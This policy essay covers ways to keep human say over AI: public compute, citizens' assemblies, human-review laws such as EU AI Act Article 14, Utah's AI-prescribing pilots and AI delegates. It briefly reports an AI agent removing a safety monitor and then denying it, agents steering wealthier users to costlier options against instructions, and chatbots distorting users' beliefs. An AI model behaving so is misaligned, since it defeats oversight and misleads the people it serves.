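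The shares would also be tiny. If the EU divided JUPITER's computing time equally among its 450 million people, each would get about 28 minutes a year on one chip. That would be enough to ask a small model many questions, but training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take the full yearly shares of roughly 150 million people.

An allowance would therefore give people influence only if they combined their shares. A union with a million members could refuse to lend its compute to firms that ignored it, much as workers once withheld their labour, provided that the firms could not buy enough compute elsewhere. Whether this happened would depend on the rules on selling. If people can sell their shares, those who need money will sell, and the allowance becomes a cash payment that leaves the compute with whoever pays most. If they cannot sell, many shares will go unused, and people with little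 interest in AI will gain nothing. One compromise would let people lend their share to a group for a year at a time but not give it up permanently.

### Commons run by their members

Groups of this kind already manage other shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that communities had run fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. The systems that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that most users could help change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

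Computing power suits a cooperative in one respect, because an hour of chip time used by one member is unavailable to everyone else, like water taken from a shared canal. Members could vote on how many hours each could take and what they owed in return. A mill town that belonged to such a cooperative might use its hours to run a model that checks the mill's figures on river levels. Of the four designs, this one lets a citizen change the most, since members write the rules themselves. But those rules bind only the cooperative, so the mill can ignore them if it has its own chips.

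The best-known attempt to build a large model this way is BLOOM, released in 2022 by BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers. They wrote their own licence and published the weights, but they trained the model on a French public supercomputer and so depended on a state grant. Training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, roughly that many operations will be enough in three years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today. These gains, which undermine a regulator's threshold, would also let a cooperative reach today's frontier, although the companies would have built more capable models by then.

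Communities probably can't afford to train a leading model from scratch. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, put the cost of the largest models at over a billion dollars and think no community process can realistically overcome that barrier. They expect communities to have more influence over systems that adapt an existing model to local needs. Downloadable models are only about three months behind the leading ones, so a cooperative could do a lot by adapting them, but it would rely on companies such as the developer of Kimi to keep giving their models away.

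Elmqvist and colleagues take inspiration from Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers backed by strong unions and legal protection won a say in how employers automated their workplaces. A community whose work nobody needs would have to gain a say by other means.

### Who writes the allocation rules

Lovén's main objection, which applies to every design, is that a few people could still capture compute for their own ends under public control. The risk would come from those who write the rules for sharing the chips instead of those who own them. A government that buys its own AI infrastructure may end up favouring one national company, which then has a strong incentive to influence the next contract.

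AI companies already try to write the rules that govern them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Companies are entitled to lobby openly, and they know things about AI that legislators need to learn. But the danger of companies writing their own rules grows if nobody else can afford to draft an alternative.

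One answer is to keep the rule-writers independent. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and that independent auditors check them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the organisations that assess the largest developers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funders. However, the developer would choose its own auditor for a separate yearly audit, and could pay it. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, but an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

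Another option is to let a citizens' assembly set the shares of public compute that go to hospitals, universities, towns and firms. A new assembly could revise the shares every two years. Officials draw members by lot, as they do for a jury, and the members hear evidence before they decide. A company cannot spend years building relationships with future members, because nobody knows who they will be.

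The influence of a citizens' assembly on computing power would depend largely on whether its decisions were binding. France convened 150 citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He later rejected some, and parliament weakened others. British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform had more power because the government had agreed in advance to put its proposal to a referendum. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005 but fell short of the 60% threshold that politicians had set.

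An assembly with binding powers could still be captured. Whoever chooses the question and the expert witnesses could influence the outcome, and few members would know enough about chips to notice what the experts left out. AI tools for group deliberation might help with this or make it worse. Assemblies are also slow, while compute needs change within months. They seem better suited to setting broad shares and priorities than to ruling on individual models, so a regulator would still hold much of the power.

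### The four tests

Control of computing power can give people more leverage than a dividend does, because firms that run on AI cannot operate without computing power. The designs differ in who gets that leverage. Regulation gives it to officials, public supercomputers give it to administrators, and allowances give it to individuals, who must act together to use it. A commons gives it to its members, but only over the chips they own.

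All of this depends on a state that can count chips and enforce its rules against the richest companies in the world, but does not use this power against its citizens. A government that could cut off the mill's compute could also cut off a newspaper's or an opposition party's, so courts would have to be able to stop it. Several independent pools of compute would be safer than one, even if they were less efficient.

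A country can build public supercomputers alone because they cost money but do not handicap its companies. Limits on AI training are riskier to adopt alone. An American limit would hold back American developers first, and because downloadable Chinese models are about three months behind, other countries might catch up before any treaty was ready. A town that pauses new data centres on its own may lose little except tax revenue, but it will not slow AI down.

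Officials can withdraw a licence or reassign computing hours fairly easily. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. But the order would be hard to give if hospitals and power stations ran on that model and had no staff who could take over. Publishing a model's weights, which Lovén's remedy requires, cannot be undone because nobody can recall the copies.

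## Laws that require a human to decide

A government that controls chips can switch an AI system off, but somebody still has to make decisions while it is running. A human-decision mandate is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to stop a decision. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". In the mill town, the law might forbid the mill's AI from taking more water from the river until a person agrees. The residents would have some say if that person worked for the council rather than the owner.

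### Four duties

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least four duties, which need different amounts of time, information and authority:

| Duty | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | Enough to study every case | The facts of the case, with or without advice from AI | To choose any lawful outcome |
| A person approves it | Enough to check every proposal before it takes effect | The proposal, and separate evidence that could show it is wrong | To refuse it |
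| A person can stop it | Enough warning to act before the damage is done | Live readings and alarms | To halt the system without asking anyone |
| A person reviews a sample afterwards | Enough for the sample only | Records of what the AI did and what followed | To correct past cases and suspend the system |

Under the first duty, an engineer at the mill would set the water intake herself. Under the last, she would read the log at the end of the month, by which time the river might already have run low in a dry week. Chin and colleagues list late information as one of the ways people lose control.

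Requiring a human to approve each decision in advance can give people less control than having them review decisions later. An engineer who has ten seconds per request and sees only the AI's recommendation will approve nearly everything. She may have more influence over how the river is managed if she can instead spend a day on each of five past decisions and suspend the system if she dislikes what she finds.

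### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its oversight rule, Article 14, to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing. Others are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under the text reproduced by activemind.legal, they must also be able to override or reverse its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Organisations that use the systems must appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority for the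 job.

Most of this amounts to the third duty, a power to stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this requirement.

None of these obligations applies yet. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, explains that the EU postponed the Annex III rules because the technical standards and inspection bodies they rely on were not ready. The amendment also softened a separate training duty.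 Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A firm could comply with it and still replace almost all its workers, as long as the system was safe and a few trained people could stop it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" has long worried lawyers. A bank, for example, might escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

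The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and sold them to banks, which then decided whom to lend to. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on the factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it.

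The ruling suggests looking at how much the human reviewer changes the outcome. If bank employees reject 99% of applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the outcome. But agreement alone doesn't prove that the employees aren't using their own judgment, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a very accurate system most of the time.

Companies may still automate a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human look at it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

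### A pilot in Utah that loosens its oversight

Utah has started to replace prior approval with later review in medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI handles only topical treatments, and the company's clinicians handle everything else.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

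| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

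The AI can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

The first stage is too small to show that serious harm is rare. If 3% of patients suffered a serious reaction, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. Seeing none among 500 patients would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would be poor for heart medicine.

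Reviewing a 10% sample does little for any one patient, since nine out of ten prescriptions escape it unless something visibly goes wrong. It is better at finding repeated faults. If the AI made the same mistake with 22 patients, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

A physician would then have to recognise the mistake.

Utah set a stricter standard for another company, Legion, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI must also pass a case to a clinician whenever the patient asks.

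Since January 2026, a third company, Doctronic, has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah's Medical Licensing Board had the expertise to judge the programme but no authority to stop it. Hooper Lundy reports that the board called for the state to suspend the programme, but the Office of AI Policy declined. One reason was that a physician was still reviewing every refill at that point, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026).

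### Do reviewers correct the machine?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies can also make a bad algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the employee using it. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

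Experiments partly support his pessimism. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The very experienced ones fell from 82% to 45%.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan suggestions from ChatGPT on six cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Physicians whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those whose suggestions had no errors. Neither study had a group that worked without AI, so the differences combine the harm from bad advice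 with the loss of good advice.

People may defer to advice whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer equally to both, replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not make the final decision more independent.

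Reviewers can do better when they have information the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow those scores. The staff had heard the callers and could look up records, which gave them grounds for disagreeing.

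A human check can make decisions less accurate. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches half of them but also wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions:

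| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI that remain | 10 | 5 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 10 | 105 |

As AI improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for requiring a human to decide. People may still want the requirement so that they can change the system's goals or hold someone responsible. Lawmakers who defend a mandate only as a safety measure may eventually find that the evidence no longer supports it.

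### More decisions than people can read

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. The number of people reviewing at any moment would have to be

10,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 333

A single reviewer could check 30 decisions an hour, or 0.3% of the total. If the AI made one mistake in a thousand decisions, the reviewer would see a mistake about every 33 hours, or roughly once a working week, and would have to stay alert the whole time to catch it.

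An organisation could send people only the difficult cases. If these made up 1% of decisions, four reviewers would be enough. But the AI, or whoever configures it, would then select which cases people see, and mistakes the AI made with high confidence would never reach them.

Reviewers can also spend less time on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes per claim. Cigna disputed the report, but the case suggests that a doctor's signature can mean very little even when the software is simple.

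The best recent evidence comes from programming, because software companies record who checks what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the proposed changes to the company's code. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times.

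| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because there were three times as many changes, people reviewed more than twice as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, even though nobody had abolished human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, or perhaps human review had never caught much. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals would miss defects that take a long time to appear, and that developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it. A company could keep its software working for years while fewer and fewer of its employees understood it.

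The evidence from public software projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations whose open projects involve AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, suggesting that a few prolific people account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation ("fleet operators" in the paper), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written changes in popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment.

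Other industries also seem to be moving people from doing work to supervising it. In April 2026 a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group reported that workers at more than 20 companies in four groups of industries spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). The group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. EconoTimes also describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

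### Why firms hollow out the rules

Competition pushes firms to spend less on human review, and the easiest way to do that without openly breaking the law is to shorten each check. At $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1. If the AI's own decision costs one cent, requiring the check makes each decision about a hundred times as expensive. A firm that cuts the check to two seconds spends less than two cents on it and can still show an inspector a signature on every file.

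A good record also weakens the case for human review of an AI's decisions. The plan for Utah's pilot already includes a reduction in review. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the AI is safe, but it means that human involvement will fall if the pilot succeeds.

The delay also gives companies that will have to comply with Article 14 at least another year to build their operations around AI. By December 2027, some of them may have few employees left who are able to oversee it, and could argue that the rule has become impractical.

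### What might make them hold

Legislatures could reserve a short list of decisions for people instead of requiring a human check on everything. Since 2025, for example, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Every insurer in the state has to pay for these reviewers, so none loses business to a local rival by obeying. People who make the decisions themselves also keep the skills to do so. The Cigna case suggests that such a law should require more than a signature, perhaps a minimum time per case or a written reason that the patient can challenge.

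The human also needs to be able to refuse without being punished. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of an aircraft, whatever the airline's schedule. Few people who supervise AI have comparable authority. A law could forbid employers to set approval quotas or to dismiss a reviewer for refusing in good faith, and could let reviewers report to a regulator as well as to a manager.

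Regulators could test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors among an AI's decisions, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. If a firm's reviewers missed too many, the regulator could require the firm to slow down. This would measure how many errors people catch, whereas checking that a stop button works doesn't show whether anyone would press it.

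Liability gives firms a reason to pay for review that works. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming legal responsibility for harm caused by its AI's output. If the law held the reviewing physician responsible instead, the company could hire one person to sign everything and take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Liability also works only for harm that a victim can prove, so nobody can sue when a town gradually loses its say over a river.

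### International promises

A country that insists on human decisions would lose less if its rivals did the same. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations should agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

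- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents openly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first aim is a power to stop AI, which still allows systems to act alone until somebody intervenes. It also does not specify who "we" are, and a company's engineers, a government and its citizens might want different things. There is no agreed text yet. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards, but G20 declarations do not legally bind members. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

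The United States and China have put even less in writing. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

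In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded this in its written account of their meeting. Both sides give up little by promising this, because launch decisions are rare and neither side wants a machine to make them. Involving a person in every military decision could put a country at a serious disadvantage in a battle between fast autonomous weapons, and neither government could easily check whether the other was doing it.

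### The four tests

A law requiring a human to decide gives power to whoever makes the decision, who may be a doctor, an official or an employee of the firm. Article 22 gives a lesser power to the person affected. The public gains influence only if it can choose or dismiss the decision-makers. But such a law can also preserve some of the bargaining power people have because they are needed. A strike by 333 reviewers would halt all 10,000 decisions an hour if the law requires their approval, but the system could keep running if the law requires only a stop button or later checks on a sample.

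These rules need courts and inspectors who can tell whether a person reviewed a decision or only signed it, and a supply of people who know the work well enough to disagree with the AI's output. They also need legislators who will keep a rule in place after the AI has performed well for years.

If only one country requires humans to make certain decisions, the harm to its economy depends on how many decisions the law covers. A council vote before a mill doubles its use of the river would add perhaps a few weeks to a project that lasts decades, but requiring a person to approve each adjustment to the pumps could make the mill uncompetitive. A country can therefore reserve large, infrequent decisions for humans without much economic harm, even if no other country does.

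Such decisions are also the ones people most need to be able to reverse, and to do that they need to keep their skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study, published in 2025, was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, a legislature that wanted to restore human decisions after a decade of automation would have to retrain people first, and it might have to rely on the AI to teach them.

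## AI systems that represent individual people

An official who must approve decisions all day cannot study every file, and the people affected by those decisions have even less time. AI delegates could help them. A delegate is an AI system that advises, negotiates or acts for one person and should serve that person's interests. If the mill applied to take more river water, each resident's delegate could read the whole application overnight, warn a family whose well might run dry, and send the family's objection to the council in the morning. If the mill offered to pay for the family's consent, the delegate could bargain over the price.

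*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes AI delegates to represent individual people at local government hearings, which many have no time to attend, and suggests extending them to state and federal lawmaking. People would then depend less on elected legislators to speak for them. Companies already offer simpler agents that read email, shop and run errands, as MK reports in *Your AI agent will run your errands*.

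### From a person's wishes to a decision

Other interests can enter at every step of a delegate's work:

| Step | What the delegate does | How other interests can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Interviews the person, reads their messages and keeps notes | The maker chooses what it asks and which answers it keeps |
| Selecting | Picks the laws, contracts and hearings that matter to the person | An employer that provides the delegate can tell it to ignore some subjects |
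| Advising | Explains the options and warns of harm | The maker may earn commission, or may have trained its own views into the model |
| Acting | Signs, pays, votes or speaks | The state can restrict what it does, and the other side can try to trick it |
| Reporting | Tells the person what it did and accepts corrections | Whoever runs it decides how easy it is to check |

The state may also be able to read a person's exchanges with their AI delegate. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude.

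People can catch more mistakes if they delegate less to AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining, compares three kinds of AI help. An adviser recommends a move, which the player can change. A coach comments on a move the player has already planned. A delegate moves for the player, who can read its reasons but cannot veto the move.

Even an honest AI representative needs to know whether to follow a person's wishes or their interests. Political theorists call a representative who acts as the voters would a "delegate", and one who follows their own judgement a "trustee". *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) cites Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol as a famous defence of trustees, and argues that designers of AI representatives now face the same choice. Suppose a resident wants the mill's money, but the AI calculates that the well is worth more. An AI acting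 as a trustee would turn the money down, which might be the better decision, but the AI would be making it instead of the resident.

### When errors lean the same way

Suppose 52% of voters favour option A, 48% favour B, and everyone votes through a delegate. The delegates misreport 5% of A's supporters as favouring B and make no other mistakes. A's share is then

52% × 0.95 = 49.4%

and A loses, even though the delegates reported 97.4% of all voters correctly.

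If the delegates had also misreported the votes of 5% of B's supporters, A would have gained 2.4 points and won with 51.8%. Errors that are equally likely on both sides shrink a lead, but on average they do not reverse it unless delegates get more than half of all votes wrong. Among 100 voters, chance would still make A lose about 15% of the time. Among a million, it would typically move A's share by only a few hundredths of a point. But adding voters does not correct the result when all the errors favour B.

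Delegates are likely to make errors of this kind because millions of them may run on the same few models. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 personal agents in 325,000 experiments on choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Given identical requests, eight agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when the user had told them to find the cheapest option. Without that instruction, a more expensive choice might sometimes be good service, since a rich traveller may want a better seat.

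The agents could infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task. Hiding financial details from them removed most of the difference, but hiding other details did not, and for insurance it could increase the difference by up to 40%. Larger and more capable models did no better, so newer models may not fix the problem.

### How AI advice changes judgement

A delegate can also influence what a person believes or wants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for three risks:

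- Reality distortion: the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user leaves decisions that express their values to the AI, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the AI wrote it.

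Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found at least one of the risks in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. A delegate that advised on politics would probably have a rate closer to 5% than to the average.

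These figures measure the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message seldom return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also approximate. Another Claude model assigned them, and over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

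Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe risk. A company that trains its delegates to win approval could therefore make them worse at protecting people's judgement, and customers might prefer the result.

People can also use AI to change political opinions deliberately. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A delegate's maker controls its training, and an employer that provides the delegate may write its instructions, so either could influence users without knowing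 much about them.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger, around 10 points. The participants had agreed to a political conversation with a chatbot, which most people would not seek out, but people might talk to their delegate every day. If delegates persuaded 5% of A's supporters to prefer B, A would still lose with 49.4% of the vote, and auditors would find that the delegates had reported every vote correctly.

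### From the Habermas Machine to AI delegates

Researchers first tested AI as a mediator between people who took part themselves. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published an experiment with an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted possible group statements and predicted which one the members would like best. The members criticised that statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

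Deliberating in rounds takes time, because everyone has to read, write and come back for the next one. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins debates on its own, writes an opinion for the user, and ranks the statements that it and other agents have proposed. The site compares the rankings to choose a winning statement, and emails users each week to ask them to check something their agent did.

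By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity score of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems were just as alike, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

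This suggests that the models' own tendencies displaced some of the users' views. It is not proof, because users may have agreed with each other, and only 33 of the opinions compared came from topic interviews.

Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct. But if only 9% of the misreported voters in the earlier example corrected their votes, A would still lose, with 49.6%. About 23% would need to do so for A to tie. Correcting an agent's notes on Habermolt changes only its future opinions, so users have to find and fix the old ones individually.

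The site's winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a group statement, with two AI models as judges. A single AI told to be specific wrote the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on. Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognise these statements as their own, but nobody asked the users, and the two judges disagreed sharply. One judge rated the specific statement as representing agents better than a baseline in 26% of clear comparisons, and the other did so in 87%.

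Deliberation can also change people's minds, because they hear reasons they had not considered. But on Habermolt, the agents exchange these reasons without their users present.

### Whom OpenAI's models serve

An AI delegate's loyalty to the person it represents depends partly on its developer's rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

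Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the Spec's five values, meaning strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This makes the model closer to a delegate, in the theorists' sense, than to Burke's trustee.

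However, users can direct the model only within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the instructions given by developers who build products on its models, who are also bound by OpenAI's limits. A developer's explicit instructions also outrank any preferences the model has inferred about a user, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains. If the mill gave every household a delegate built on OpenAI's technology, the mill would be the developer. It could instruct the delegate to deal only with household bills, and the delegate's inference that a resident loves the river would not override that instruction.

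OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Even perfect compliance would protect a person's choices only when they used the model, and would not make a council or a company respond to those choices.

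### What would make delegates add power

Someone has to be legally responsible when a delegate is disloyal. Fiduciaries are people, such as trustees, who must by law put another person's interests first. Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot be fiduciaries because they are not legal persons, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). The duty would therefore have to fall on a company. Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because they control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, and that these duties apply even if the user has suffered no harm.

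Courts would also need evidence of disloyalty. Loyal Agent Evals, a project that tests AI agents against legal duties, uses 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Regulators could ask a random sample of people to vote in person and compare each person's vote with their delegate's. With the errors in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 would reveal about 26 votes that had moved from A to B and none that had moved the other way. That pattern would be very unlikely to occur by chance, so a small audit could find a bias that most users would never notice.

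Delegates would also have to be similarly good. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain over consumer goods and found that some models got their users significantly better deals than others. A landlord who can afford the best model might gain at the expense of a tenant with a free one. But the tenant could still be better off than before if the landlord already had a lawyer and the tenant had nobody. A public minimum standard for delegates, perhaps supported by compute allowances, would narrow the gap.

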